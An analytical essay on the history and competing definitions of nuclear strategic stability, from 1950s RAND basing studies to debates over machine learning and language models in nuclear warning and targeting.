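# Strategic stability: what it means and how to judge AI in nuclear warning and targeting

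## Nuclear forces, warning and the fear of a first strike

In its narrow sense, strategic stability means that neither of two nuclear-armed rivals feels pressed to use, alert or build nuclear forces out of fear of a first strike, a nuclear attack meant to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. American analysts arrived at the idea in the 1950s, after noticing that a large arsenal might invite the attack it was supposed to deter if an enemy could destroy it on the ground. The term has since spread into treaties, official doctrine and summit statements, often with a wider meaning. It is again at the centre of debate because armed forces are adopting software that finds targets, analyses sensor data and drafts advice.

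An analyst judging whether a nuclear relationship is stable needs to take several steps in order. The first is to define stability, because the same technology can look harmless under one definition and dangerous under another. The analyst then decides how much stability matters relative to other aims and checks whether the rival means the same thing by the word. Once these questions are settled, it makes sense to measure what either side would gain by striking first. That measurement is the baseline for testing each machine-assisted system, meaning software that detects, classifies, tracks or advises while people still decide. Finally, the analyst traces how the rival would rearm in response and chooses a remedy.

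### How nuclear forces survive an attack

Deterrence by retaliation depends on the weapons that survive an attack. A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Counterforce is the targeting of an opponent's nuclear forces and command systems rather than its cities. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the command that runs American nuclear forces lists intercontinental ballistic missiles, missiles on submarines, and bombers as the three components of those forces. Russia and China, unlike the United States, carry some of their intercontinental missiles on trucks.

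A silo is a hardened shaft in the ground that holds one missile. Attackers know where it is, so its only protection is its strength. To destroy it, an attacker has to land a warhead very close, and planners usually assign two warheads to each silo in case one fails. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), a study by the research organisation that advised the US Air Force, explained that shelter works because it "exploits the essential inaccuracy of missiles". As guidance improves, the same silo provides less protection.

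Mobile launchers and bombers rely on movement to survive an attack. In a crisis, a missile truck can leave its garrison for forest or tunnels, where the attacker must find it or hit a large area with many warheads. It has thin armour, so it is an easy target while parked in its garrison. Bombers on a runway are even easier targets, but their crews can take off when an alarm sounds and wait in the air. Missile submarines on patrol rely on hiding, and need neither armour nor warning as long as the enemy cannot track them. In port, they are as exposed as bombers on a runway.

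A retaliatory force must do more than survive an attack. The best-known essay on the subject, *The Delicate Balance of Terror* by Albert Wohlstetter of RAND (1958), set out six hurdles for such a force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences there, and destroy its target in spite of shelters. Weapons that do well at one hurdle often do badly at another. Submarines are particularly good at surviving an attack but have trouble receiving the decision to retaliate, because an enemy may jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres ashore. Large fleets of missile trucks raise the risk of accidents in peacetime.

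The essay also uses arithmetic to challenge the common belief that a handful of bombs is enough to deter an attack. A journalist had written that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter assumed the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, and estimated the chance of any one surviving at about one in a million. Adding bases would not solve the problem, because they cost far more to add than to destroy. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that might destroy it cost about 16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that fail or miss, the attacker had a cost advantage of at least ten to one.

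### From the first sensor to the leader's decision

Wohlstetter's third hurdle is now called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. It covers the sensors, links, procedures and people through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. NC3 is one of US Strategic Command's six assigned responsibilities, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, which Correll answered in 2025 before the Senate confirmed him to head the command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) counts more than a hundred separate NC3 systems owned by the Air Force alone.

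Missile flight times limit how long a country has to detect and assess an attack. A silo-based missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States in either direction. A missile from a submarine near the coast takes ten to fifteen minutes, or less on a flattened path. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors within a minute or two of launch. Ground radars can't detect the warheads until they rise above the radar's horizon, which may take ten minutes or more in an intercontinental attack. The United States normally checks whether the two kinds of sensor agree, since a glint of sunlight that causes a false alarm in an infrared telescope should not also cause one in a radar. Duty officers then assess the data and bring senior commanders and the president into a conference.

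These steps leave the president little time to decide. Suppose an attacking missile takes thirty minutes to arrive and radar confirms the attack at minute twelve. If officers need three minutes to assess it and reach the president, and it takes another five to send the launch order down the chain of command and get the missiles clear of their silos, the president has ten minutes. If a submarine missile takes twelve minutes to arrive and radar confirms it at minute five, the same steps end at minute thirteen, a minute after impact, even if the president decides instantly. These figures are illustrative, but no plausible change to them would give the president a comfortable margin.

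Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before enemy warheads land. It appeals most to a state whose missiles would not survive the attack, because a state that trusts its submarines to survive can wait. According to Shanahan, leaders facing this choice may have "mere minutes" to decide, though in other crises they might have days or weeks.

A commander can launch bombers on thin evidence because they turn back unless they receive a further order. Wohlstetter pointed out that a missile can't be dependably recalled, so the decision to fire one needs much clearer evidence, takes longer and "is less likely to be made at all". Under launch on warning, leaders have very little time to make this decision, even though they can't reliably reverse it.

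### How analysts discovered the problem

Two books published in 1946 each contained half of the idea of strategic stability. *The Absolute Weapon*, edited by the Yale political scientist Bernard Brodie, treated atomic bombs as a threat to cities and retaliation as the answer. Brodie wrote that from then on the military establishment's "chief purpose must be to avert" wars (reprinted in RAND's 2021 history of its air-base research). William Borden's *There Will Be No Time* appeared weeks later and found fewer readers. Borden expected the first attacks to target the other side's atomic forces, in a "war-between-the-bases", with cities left for later. In the opening chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), Michael Gerson interprets Borden as having identified the danger, vulnerable forces, and Brodie the remedy, assured retaliation.

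For some years, the large American lead in nuclear weapons made the danger of a first strike hard to see. By Gerson's figures, the United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons in 1953 and the Soviet Union had 120. But only aircraft could deliver them, and American aircraft were parked close together on a few airfields. In 1951 the Air Force had asked RAND to study where to base its bombers. The resulting report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), began as a comparison of costs, including those from distance to targets, fuel, supply lines and losses to fighters. It examined a force of mainly B-47s, some 1,600 medium bombers and their reconnaissance versions. Most would stay at about thirty bases in the United States in peacetime and fly overseas when war began.

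The study became famous for its estimate of bomber losses in a single hypothetical mass attack in 1956. If the Soviet Union used 120 atomic bombs and the bases had no adequate warning, the medium-bomber force could lose 75 to 85 percent of its aircraft. With adequate warning, crews could fly their aircraft out and the loss would fall below 20 percent. Gerson gives the yield as 40 kilotons per bomb, between two and three times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and places these losses at the overseas bases. The study's own summary places them at bases in the United States and calls the forces overseas "even more vulnerable". Five-sixths of the overseas bases lay within a hundred miles of the sea, where warning would be too short for most crews to escape. The location of the losses matters because, if bases in the United States were this vulnerable, pulling the bombers home would not have been enough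 without better radar and faster crews.

Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended keeping the bombers at home and using foreign airfields only for refuelling, with stops of two or three hours at those near enemy territory. They rated adding concrete protection, fighters or bases lower because a larger Soviet stockpile could offset those measures, while an empty runway would remain a poor target however many bombs the enemy had. But Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, judged that the defences then planned or recommended for the bombers would be entirely ineffective against an intercontinental missile, which would arrive with essentially no warning.

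Protection took years to build, and in the meantime Washington relied on pre-emption, or striking first in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent. Preventive war, which official policy had rejected in 1950, starts without that belief. According to Gerson, President Eisenhower planned for pre-emption because he expected any major war in Europe to go nuclear at once and knew that the bombers might not survive the first hour. Of the 45 American storage sites for atomic weapons, 38 were on bomber bases, which the Soviet Union would hit first. Eisenhower told advisers that an attack already in the air could be called back, but "if it stayed on the ground it might never get off".

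RAND's 1956 study rejected planning to strike first as a stopgap. An American government would need time and wide consultation before deciding to strike, and would probably lose surprise in the process. More fundamentally, such a plan does not deter an enemy who sees that the bombers are exposed, because that enemy could win "if and only if he struck first" and would feel compelled to try. The study estimated that a remedy would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence. It also called the possibility of protecting one's own force the most important element of "stability", an early use of the word in this sense.

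Official thinking moved more slowly. In February 1955 a panel under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave Eisenhower a report on surprise attack that divided the years ahead into periods. The United States would have a growing lead until about 1960, and might then lose it. From the mid-1960s both sides would have enough large weapons to destroy each other, whoever struck first. The Killian report called this last period one of "instability" and urged the country to delay or escape it, though later theorists would treat the same condition as the defining feature of a stable balance. Its remedies were all steps for the United States to take alone, including radar lines further out, more bases so that bombers could leave in time, and top priority for an intercontinental missile.

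In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, protested against American flights with nuclear weapons over the Arctic. He said that Soviet radars also picked up meteors and electronic disturbances, and that if Soviet bombers also took off each time such signals appeared, the two fleets might meet over the ice and each conclude that the other had begun a war. Experts from five Western and five Eastern countries met in Geneva from 10 November to 18 December to discuss surprise attack, but reached no agreement. The American delegation wanted a technical discussion of inspecting weapons. The Soviet delegation argued that inspection would only give notice of an attack, and asked for a one-third cut in foreign troops in Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany.

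The preparations had more effect than the meeting. A draft of Wohlstetter's essay circulated among the Western participants in Washington, and Gerson singles out a paragraph near its end that compares the two sides to gunfighters in a Western. If each could destroy the other's forces by firing first, each would be safer shooting early, but neither would have a reason to shoot if both could always retaliate. The economist Thomas Schelling developed that paragraph into a theory of how the fear of attack could itself cause one. To extend the argument from American vulnerability to mutual vulnerability, analysts had to assume that Soviet leaders would reason as American leaders did, and Gerson notes that they had little evidence for this assumption.

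The United States then changed its forces in line with this argument. According to Schelling's foreword to Colby and Gerson, it kept some bombers in the air at all times, retired missiles that took longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, and put new ones in dispersed silos and on submarines.

### Fixed rules, trained models and language models

As early as 1954, the basing study by Wohlstetter and colleagues proposed evacuating bombers automatically on warning. It called for "continuous statistical evaluation of unknown aircraft" on the radar network, with a threshold that would trigger the evacuation. They suggested setting the threshold low enough to be crossed two or three times a year, as a drill. A false alarm would waste fuel and disrupt the crews' sleep, but the bombers would return to base. Nobody could have set such a threshold for missiles, because they can't be recalled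 after launch.

That proposal uses fixed-rule automation, in which engineers specify in advance what the system does with each input. Computers in warning networks have largely worked this way since the 1960s. They discard radar returns that do not move like a missile, calculate a path for the rest, and raise an alert if a path ends on home territory. These programs can fail, and people in both the United States and the Soviet Union have had to overrule false alarms. After a failure, however, an engineer can still read the rules and find the fault.

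Machine learning replaces the written rule with one that the software derives from examples. A computer-vision model trained on thousands of labelled pictures of missile trucks will estimate the probability that a new picture shows one. This method can find patterns that nobody could write down as rules, but it needs examples, and there are none for nuclear attack. *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, notes that developers may have to use simulations and war games instead, whose assumptions are then built into the model. It adds that the officer who has to act on such a system's conclusion may be unable to get an explanation for it from the system.

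Language models learn from text and produce text, such as report summaries, lists of options and draft plans. They typically err by making fluent but unfounded statements. Developers also use them to build agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps across several computer systems with little or no supervision.

In their public statements, officials keep all of these learning systems away from the launch decision. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that human beings should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making", with the software subordinate to human authority. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, quotes that testimony and writes that there is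 no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. The two statements are consistent only if Cotton meant the staff work around a nuclear decision. He did not say so in the published sentence, and American doctrine counts monitoring the situation and planning, as well as the decision itself, among the functions of nuclear command.

Shanahan describes the learning systems of 2025 as close to NC3 but outside it. Project Maven used computer vision for conventional intelligence. Federal agencies were testing language models, some tailored for government use, and agents were spreading through commercial software, with military adoption "highly likely". Shanahan judged the language models of September 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Part of that judgment will become outdated as models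 improve. The rest of the argument does not depend on their quality, because a summary that a language model drafts for an ordinary purpose can pass into a broader assessment, and from there into nuclear planning, without anyone telling the leader who reads it that a machine helped write it.

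## Choosing a definition

The early strategists took the word "stability" from elementary physics, according to Schelling's foreword to Colby and Gerson. An equilibrium is stable if it recovers from a disturbance. They usually spoke of the "stability of deterrence", which required each side's ability to retaliate to survive an attack. Later writers applied the word to other things, including the peace between two states and the condition of a whole region.

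### How fear of an attack can cause one

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether a small chance of attack could grow because each side feared what the other feared. Suppose that whoever fires first will destroy most of the other's weapons. Even a government that does not want war must consider that its rival might fire. The rival, just as reluctant, must consider the same thing, and also that the first government may strike out of fear. Either might then strike because waiting looks more dangerous. In another RAND paper that year, which Gerson quotes in Colby and Gerson, Schelling described the motive as "the fear of being a poor second for not going first" and suggested that it might be the main incentive for starting a total war.

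Equal arsenals do not remove this motive. Stability depends on whether each side can retaliate after being hit, which can be true even when one side has many more weapons. Schelling therefore sorted weapons by what they could destroy. A "good" weapon can hurt only people and can't damage the other side's striking force, while a "bad" one rewards its owner for firing first. A missile too inaccurate to hit a silo is "good" in this sense, perverse as that sounds, because it gives neither side a reason to fire first.

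Schelling (1980) took the problem further in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, using the case of an armed householder who meets an armed burglar downstairs. If both calculate coolly, and each knows how likely the other is to shoot out of sheer preference, their fears do not feed each other. Either that likelihood is high enough to make one of them shoot in self-defence, in which case both shoot, or it is too low, and neither has anything further to fear. But if people shoot from nerves, one person's fright makes a shot more likely, which frightens the other more, and the danger climbs. A committee might behave similarly, because its members have different thresholds and more of them would vote to attack as the estimated danger rose. In this account, the weapons create the motive to attack, but whether anyone acts on it depends partly on nerves and votes.

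The fear of surprise attack explains how two states might go to war when both would rather avoid it, but some other quarrel has to bring them close to war first. Schelling did not offer this as a general theory of war. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he wrote that arms can "hardly be considered the exclusively determining factors in international conflict", though he added that they are not neutral either.

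### Warner's three uses

Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, begins with a list by Edward Warner, who represented the US secretary of defense at the talks on the New START arms treaty. Warner had noticed that people use "strategic stability" in three broad ways:

- Neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear force (arms-race stability). This is the incentive sense.
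- Nuclear-armed states are not fighting each other. This is the no-war sense.
- The states of a region, or of the world, enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations. This is the peaceful-order sense.

Each definition has merits. The incentive sense focuses on things engineers and negotiators can change, such as the number of warheads on a missile. The Soviet Union and the United States came close to this definition in a 1990 joint statement. The no-war sense covers what most people fear, since any war between nuclear states could escalate. The peaceful-order sense covers the political disputes that lead states to war, so it includes measures such as settling a border, which may do more for safety than building a stronger silo.

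Governments move between these senses without saying so. The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2010 used "stable", "stability" and "instability" 49 times in its main text, by Acton's count, and defined none of them. Most of these uses fit the incentive sense. For instance, the review proposed to leave only one warhead on each land-based missile. An attacker who uses two warheads against a silo destroys more warheads than it uses if the missile inside carries three, but fewer if it carries one. The review also argued that ratifying the treaty banning nuclear tests would strengthen strategic stability by making nuclear weapons less prominent in other countries' strategies, which has little to do with anyone's fear of a first strike.

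Some experts have deliberately widened the term to fit a world of nine nuclear states. In *Contemplating Strategic Stability in a New Multipolar Nuclear World*, Legvold describes how a State Department advisory board in 2016, and later a working group of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, drifted towards "reducing the risk of nuclear war". One member of the working group spoke of being on a trajectory where nuclear risks are receding. Legvold replies that a definition this wide applies everywhere but does not settle the hard questions, such as which steps or agreements would count as progress. The definition also describes a trend, so two states could satisfy it while their forces remained dangerously exposed.

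Cold War history gives another reason to keep the senses separate. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) points out that Moscow and Washington reached an understanding over Germany and Berlin in 1963, when American nuclear superiority was still overwhelming. Their détente broke down in the 1970s, after treaties had confirmed that each could destroy the other. Political relations improved while the nuclear balance was unstable and worsened once it was stable, though the essay does not claim that the stable balance caused the breakdown. This history would be hard to describe if one word meant both good political relations and a stable nuclear balance.

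### Acton's case for a narrow definition

Acton narrows the incentive sense. Warner counted every incentive to use nuclear weapons first, but Acton counts only the incentive that comes from fear that the other side is about to use them. If a state with a collapsing army fires a nuclear weapon to stop the invader, Warner would call that instability, while Acton would call it a failure of deterrence or policy and look for its causes elsewhere.

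One argument for this restriction is that the two dangers need different remedies. A government worried about pre-emption can protect its forces and command posts, improve its warning sensors and set up better communication links with its rival. These measures do little to help a weak state that relies on nuclear weapons because it expects to lose a conventional war. To reduce the danger in that case, the state's rivals might have to narrow the conventional imbalance, find non-nuclear answers to chemical and biological weapons, or stop threatening to overthrow its government.

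The other argument is that reducing one danger may increase the other. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American scholars, argued in 2009 that the United States should be able to destroy all or nearly all of a smaller adversary's nuclear weapons. They worried that a leader facing defeat might fire a nuclear weapon to make Washington back down. They accepted that such a capability might push the adversary towards a hair-trigger posture, but judged the benefits greater. Americans had a similar dispute in the Cold War over damage limitation, which means reducing the harm a state would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying or intercepting enemy weapons. Its supporters thought it would make Moscow less willing to attack in Europe, and were willing to accept a slightly higher risk of Soviet pre-emption in return. Acton takes no side in these disputes, but using one word for both dangers makes it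 impossible to weigh one against the other.

Crisis stability in this sense depends on more than the state of the weapons. Glenn Kent and David Thaler of RAND gave the standard account of first-strike stability in 1989. It exists when leaders on both sides, having considered how vulnerable the forces are, do not see the other side as pressed by those forces to strike first. That covers hardness, accuracy, mobility and missile defence, which analysts can model. Acton calls first-strike stability necessary but insufficient for crisis stability, because emotion, bad advice, misreading and poor communication can also push a leader to fire. Schelling's burglar example also supports this. First-strike stability could also fail without a crisis, through a surprise attack in a time of calm.

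Another RAND study uses "first-strike stability" differently, to mean the likelihood that nobody will launch a large-scale nuclear attack on an opponent's homeland during some period, such as the next hundred years. This is a forecast of events, so it depends on leaders and alliances as well as weapons. A reader who finds the term in a table should check which quantity the figures represent.

Acton also thinks Cold War analysts focused too much on one response to fear, an all-out attack on the enemy's arsenal. A frightened government might more plausibly use one or a few weapons to scare its opponent into stopping. In 2013, Russia was the only country with anything close to the ability to disarm the United States, so limited nuclear use was the more likely form of crisis instability with every other American adversary.

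### From seconds to years

Most writers define strategic stability as crisis stability plus arms-race stability, and treat the two as separate. Acton argues that they are the same thing on different timescales, because a state that fears a nuclear attack on its forces has several possible responses, which differ mainly in how long they take.

The fastest option is to fire, which may take anything from seconds to days. Soviet war plans in the 1960s depended entirely on pre-empting an American attack, partly because Moscow was convinced that Washington planned to do the same. A state can also raise the alert level of its forces within hours or days. China's defence minister, Lin Biao, did this in October 1969, at the height of a border crisis with the Soviet Union, because he feared an imminent nuclear attack. In August 1978 the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases and dispersed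 aircraft from them after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast.

A government can move its existing weapons within months. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, learned in early 1962 that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the previous summer, and this helped prompt the decision to send missiles to Cuba. A government can also build more weapons, or new kinds, over years. Acton believes the same worry about survival was an important reason for the large expansion of long-range forces that Khrushchev approved in 1962. No state has yet used nuclear weapons out of fear of an impending attack, but these slower responses have been common. Dispersing launchers raises the chance that one is fired by accident or without orders, and a rival may read a building programme as preparation for an attack.

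Under the resulting definition, two states that deter each other have a stable relationship when neither side "has or perceives an incentive to change its force posture" for fear that the other would be first to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. Changing posture includes firing, alerting, moving and building weapons. "Has or perceives" means that a well-founded fear and a groundless one both count. Acton had earlier treated any incentive to enlarge a nuclear force as arms-race instability, but later limited the term to build-ups that come from fear of the opponent's first use. That excludes weapons a government buys because its arms industry lobbied for them.

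This definition is difficult to apply for two reasons. First, it mentions only nuclear first use, although Acton says elsewhere in the chapter that a full account must include conventional weapons able to destroy nuclear forces and missile defences that could intercept the surviving missiles. Anyone using the definition should include both, because a missile crew under threat has the same reason to launch quickly whether the incoming warheads are nuclear or conventional. Second, new weapons are easy to misinterpret. If a state builds submarines because its silos are exposed, the relationship was unstable, but the submarines may make it more stable. The number of new weapons alone therefore can't show whether stability is increasing or decreasing.

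Acton concedes that "strategic stability" is too grand a name for this idea, because it seems to imply a prediction about whether states will get along. He suggests that "deterrence stability" might have been better, which is almost what Schelling's generation called it. Under either name, it would be one of several tests of a nuclear policy, along with the policy's cost and its effects on deterrence and allies.

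### Colby and Horowitz

In his chapter in Colby and Gerson, Elbridge Colby agrees that states should remove the fear of a disarming strike, but argues that this is not enough. He considers a situation stable when neither side has any reason to use nuclear weapons except the "vindication of its vital interests in extreme circumstances". A relationship can therefore still count as stable even if a state uses nuclear weapons first to stop major aggression against interests that it has established and others understand.

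The reason is that if everyone believed nobody would ever use nuclear weapons first, an aggressor could start a conventional war without worrying that it might turn nuclear. That belief might also be wrong, and an attacker who trusted it could cross a line that the defender was ready to protect with nuclear weapons. Colby was thinking particularly of American allies, since the United States had promised to defend them with nuclear weapons if necessary.

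The definition leads directly to specific recommendations about weapons. Colby recommended that each American missile submarine set aside two missiles, each with four low-yield warheads, for strikes that an opponent could recognise as limited. He thought rivals should have some limited options too, so that they wouldn't launch a massive attack because they had nothing smaller, but that the American options should be better.

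Legvold doubts that this would work in a crisis. The adversary would have to know where vital American interests begin and recognise a limited strike as limited, even though it might look like the start of a massive one. Legvold notes that Russia interpreted low-yield warheads for American submarines as a sign that Washington was lowering the threshold for nuclear use.

The definition has another weakness as a measure, because it lets each government certify its own plans for first use as stabilising. Colby admits that nobody can neatly define terms such as "reasonably conceived" interests, and considers some ambiguity useful. He says the published American and Russian doctrines of 2010 both pass the test, but neither shows whether either country's forces would survive an attack. The worry behind the definition is still serious, and an analyst can account for it by asking separately whether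 a more secure nuclear balance would make conventional war more tempting.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) defines the term for two or more countries and for a broader set of wars. Countries have a strategically stable relationship if they "perceive a stable balance of power (including capabilities and intentions)" and so have no need to start or escalate a war unless it is deliberate. Horowitz considers a war deliberate when one or both sides believe that a challenge to their core interests has left them no other recourse.

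This is useful for studying military software, much of which will enter conventional forces first. Horowitz considers, for example, leaders who fear losing a fast conventional war before they have time to think about nuclear weapons. They might adopt launch on warning, or authorise subordinates in advance to fire. Including intentions also helps explain why the same missile alarms one neighbour but not another.

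But the definition is circular, because it uses the word "stable" without explaining what makes a balance stable. The word "deliberate" is also ambiguous. A president who strikes first for fear of being struck has made a decision, and may sincerely believe that there was no other recourse. Horowitz avoids this reading by adding that, if both sides want to avoid war, neither should feel pressed to strike pre-emptively, and the definition works only with that addition. It also depends entirely on perception. Suppose a state's submarines have become trackable and neither side has realised it. The relationship still counts as stable because both sides perceive a balance. Under Acton's wording it is not stable, because the state already has a reason to change its posture.

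### Five events under six definitions

The differences are easier to see in particular cases. The table shows whether each definition would count an event as destabilising.

| Definition | Better satellite for tracking mobile launchers | False alarm of a missile attack | Nuclear use by a state losing a conventional war | Border war between nuclear states | Trade war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner, incentive sense | Yes | Yes, if leaders feel pressed to fire | Yes | Only if it creates a reason for first use or a build-up | No |
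| Warner, no-war sense | Only if fighting follows | Only if fighting follows | Yes, though the war already counted | Yes | No |
| Warner, peaceful-order sense | Yes, if it sours relations | Yes, if it sours relations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acton | Yes, if it endangers the launchers or their owner thinks so | Yes, if leaders doubt that their forces would survive | No, unless fear of enemy nuclear use prompted it | Only if it makes either side fear enemy nuclear use | No |
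| Colby | Yes, if it threatens retaliation | Yes, if it could prompt a launch | No, if the use is limited and vital interests are at stake | No, unless it creates other reasons for nuclear use | No |
| Horowitz | Yes, if either side stops perceiving a balance | Yes, if it could start an unwanted war | No, if deliberate | No, if deliberate | No |

The satellite is the most useful example for someone deciding whether to buy one. Under the no-war definition, it counts as harmless until fighting starts. The definitions based on incentives let a buyer judge it earlier, because the owner of the launchers may respond within days by dispersing them, or within years by building more. That judgment depends on facts such as how long the satellite can follow a launcher and how quickly a weapon could reach it.

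A false alarm is harder to classify, because the alarm is an event and stability is a condition. Schelling notes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that warning systems may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and that, for a given budget, stricter criteria against one mistake usually allow more of the other. The effect of a false alarm depends on whether a country's forces could survive an attack. In a 1959 memorandum that Gerson quotes in Colby and Gerson, Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, warned that leaders with vulnerable missiles may lose them if they wait, but will have started a devastating war if they fire on false information. Burke had an interest in this argument because he was promoting the Navy's submarines, but he was right that a force able to survive gives its leaders time to find out whether an alarm is real. Schelling, in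 *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, also looked to survivable forces as protection against false alarms.

By the same reasoning, Acton's wording is slightly too narrow, because it refers to what an adversary might do "in a crisis". A false alarm can come when there is no crisis, and the officers who see it may believe that an attack has already begun. It makes sense to include such cases, since the pressure comes from the same fear of losing the force. Otherwise an analyst could call a warning system safe merely because relations were good when it failed.

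The definitions disagree most about nuclear use by the losing side in a war. Warner's incentive sense always counts it as instability, while Colby may consider it compatible with stability. Acton counts it as instability only if the loser fired because it expected a nuclear attack. In a real war, the motives could be mixed. If conventional bombing destroyed some of the loser's launchers along with its army, its leader might fire both to stop the advance and to avoid losing the remaining launchers. An analyst would then have to assess the two motives separately and say how much each contributed.

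### A rule for choosing

The best definition is the narrowest one under which the change being studied can affect stability before anyone has fired. Dangers outside it should keep their own names. For machine-assisted warning and targeting, this rule favours Acton's definition with the additions for conventional weapons and for alarms outside a crisis. This amended definition amounts to strategic stability in the narrow sense, which depends on the fear of a first strike. Better tracking software can increase that fear and a more reliable warning system can reduce it, so the definition gives an engineer or a general something to examine.

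Other questions may need other definitions. A diplomat trying to prevent a border war needs the no-war sense, and someone judging a nuclear guarantee to an ally must ask Colby's question about aggression below the nuclear level. Both should say which sense they mean, and a finding about stability in one sense should not be used as evidence about stability in another.

A narrow definition also lets historians investigate what stability causes. Strategists have long worried about the "stability-instability paradox", the idea that states confident of a nuclear stalemate will feel freer to fight smaller wars. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* observes that a stable balance might instead make crises rarer, by convincing both sides that they can't change their position. Historians can test these two ideas against each other only if stability means something other than the absence of war, because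 otherwise the paradox contradicts itself.

Under a narrow definition, two states can have a stable relationship that is still dangerous. Both could have perfectly secure forces while one of them planned to use a nuclear weapon as soon as its army began to lose. An assessment should report such dangers alongside its judgment on stability, because leaving them out would mislead readers.

Mixing the senses of "strategic stability" can spoil an argument even when everyone reasons well. Two advisers might disagree about a system that could find and destroy nearly all of an adversary's missiles. The first calls it stabilising because a leader losing a conventional war would no longer dare to fire a nuclear weapon to force a halt. The second calls it destabilising because the same leader would want to fire before losing the missiles. To use invented numbers, the system might cut the chance of a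 coercive shot in a given war from 10 percent to 4, but raise the chance of a pre-emptive one from 1 percent to 5. If these are treated as separate outcomes, the total chance of nuclear use falls from 11 percent to 9. The first adviser is then right that nuclear use has become less likely overall, even though strategic stability in the narrow sense has become much worse, as the second says.

As long as the advisers argue over whether the system is "stabilising", neither has much reason to estimate the other's number. Once they separate the two dangers, they can see that the system cuts the chance of coercive use by six percentage points, so it lowers the total only if it adds fewer than six points to the chance of pre-emptive use. If the chance of pre-emptive use rose to 9 percent instead of 5, the total would climb to 13 percent. The advisers may still disagree about that chance, but they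 can now look for evidence about how the adversary would react to losing its missiles.

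## Deciding how much weight stability deserves

An analyst who has defined stability knows what to measure, but not how much weight to give the result in a decision. Several strategists think stability should count for very little. By 1988 they included Albert Wohlstetter, whose essay on the "delicate" balance had done much to start the study of stability thirty years earlier.

### Politics and the causes of war

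In 1988, Wohlstetter and Stephen Prowse rejected strategic stability because it seemed to assume that countries attack each other mainly out of a mistaken fear of being attacked. David Yost, an American scholar of nuclear policy, complained in 2011 that Cold War theories of stability treated the characteristics of forces as the decisive factor in whether countries go to war. Acton quotes both criticisms in Colby and Gerson's book, where the strategists C. Dale Walton and Colin Gray make a similar case at length.

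Walton and Gray note that the nuclear balance hardly changed between 1988 and 1989, yet by that autumn Moscow's allies in Eastern Europe were in upheaval and nobody could safely predict how the Soviets would react. They credit the peaceful end of the Cold War mainly to Mikhail Gorbachev's character, sound judgment in Washington and good luck. For twenty years negotiators had argued over the details of missiles, while few people had considered how to keep the Soviet Union from lashing out if its empire collapsed.

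In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin questions the history behind the early theory. Strategists in the 1950s took Pearl Harbor as the model of a surprise attack, although Washington had demanded that Japan leave China and give up its gains in Southeast Asia, and both governments understood that these demands made war very likely. These strategists also treated the First World War as an accident that mobilisation timetables had forced on Europe, whereas most historians now attribute it to deliberate political choices. Even the 1963 understanding over Berlin was a political bargain, in which the United States agreed to keep West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union dropped its demands on West Berlin.

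Acton replies that advocates of stability, including Schelling, never denied that the main causes of war are political. As the political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1991, unstable forces can make a political conflict worse but would not cause a war where no such conflict existed. Yost attributes the long peace between the superpowers partly to their deep fear of nuclear war. Acton answers that this fear could restrain leaders only while they saw no way to avoid the worst of such a war by striking first.

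Gavin's examples also come from a slower kind of war. In 1914 governments had days to reconsider while their armies mobilised, whereas a president facing a missile attack may have ten minutes. His examples are good evidence that wars need a political cause, but weaker evidence that leaders with so little time would keep control of events.

The reply does limit how much stability can matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states have a 5 percent chance of a severe crisis in any year, and that fear of a first strike turns 2 percent of such crises into nuclear war. The annual risk is then one in a thousand. Settling a dispute that causes half the crises would halve that risk. Protecting the forces well enough to halve the 2 percent figure would reduce it equally, but the settlement would also prevent some conventional wars. However, a settlement needs the rival's agreement, while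 a government can harden its silos or send its submarines to sea without it. This is a good reason to work on the forces even when politics is the deeper problem.

### Whether fear of a first strike strengthens deterrence

Some strategists want an adversary to worry about an American first strike. Their argument began with the defence of Europe. The United States had promised to protect its allies from a larger Soviet army, and might have had to use nuclear weapons first to do so. The promise was hard to believe because Soviet retaliation could then have destroyed American cities. If the United States could destroy most Soviet missiles before they were launched, its losses would be smaller and its promise more credible. Moscow would then be less likely to start a war.

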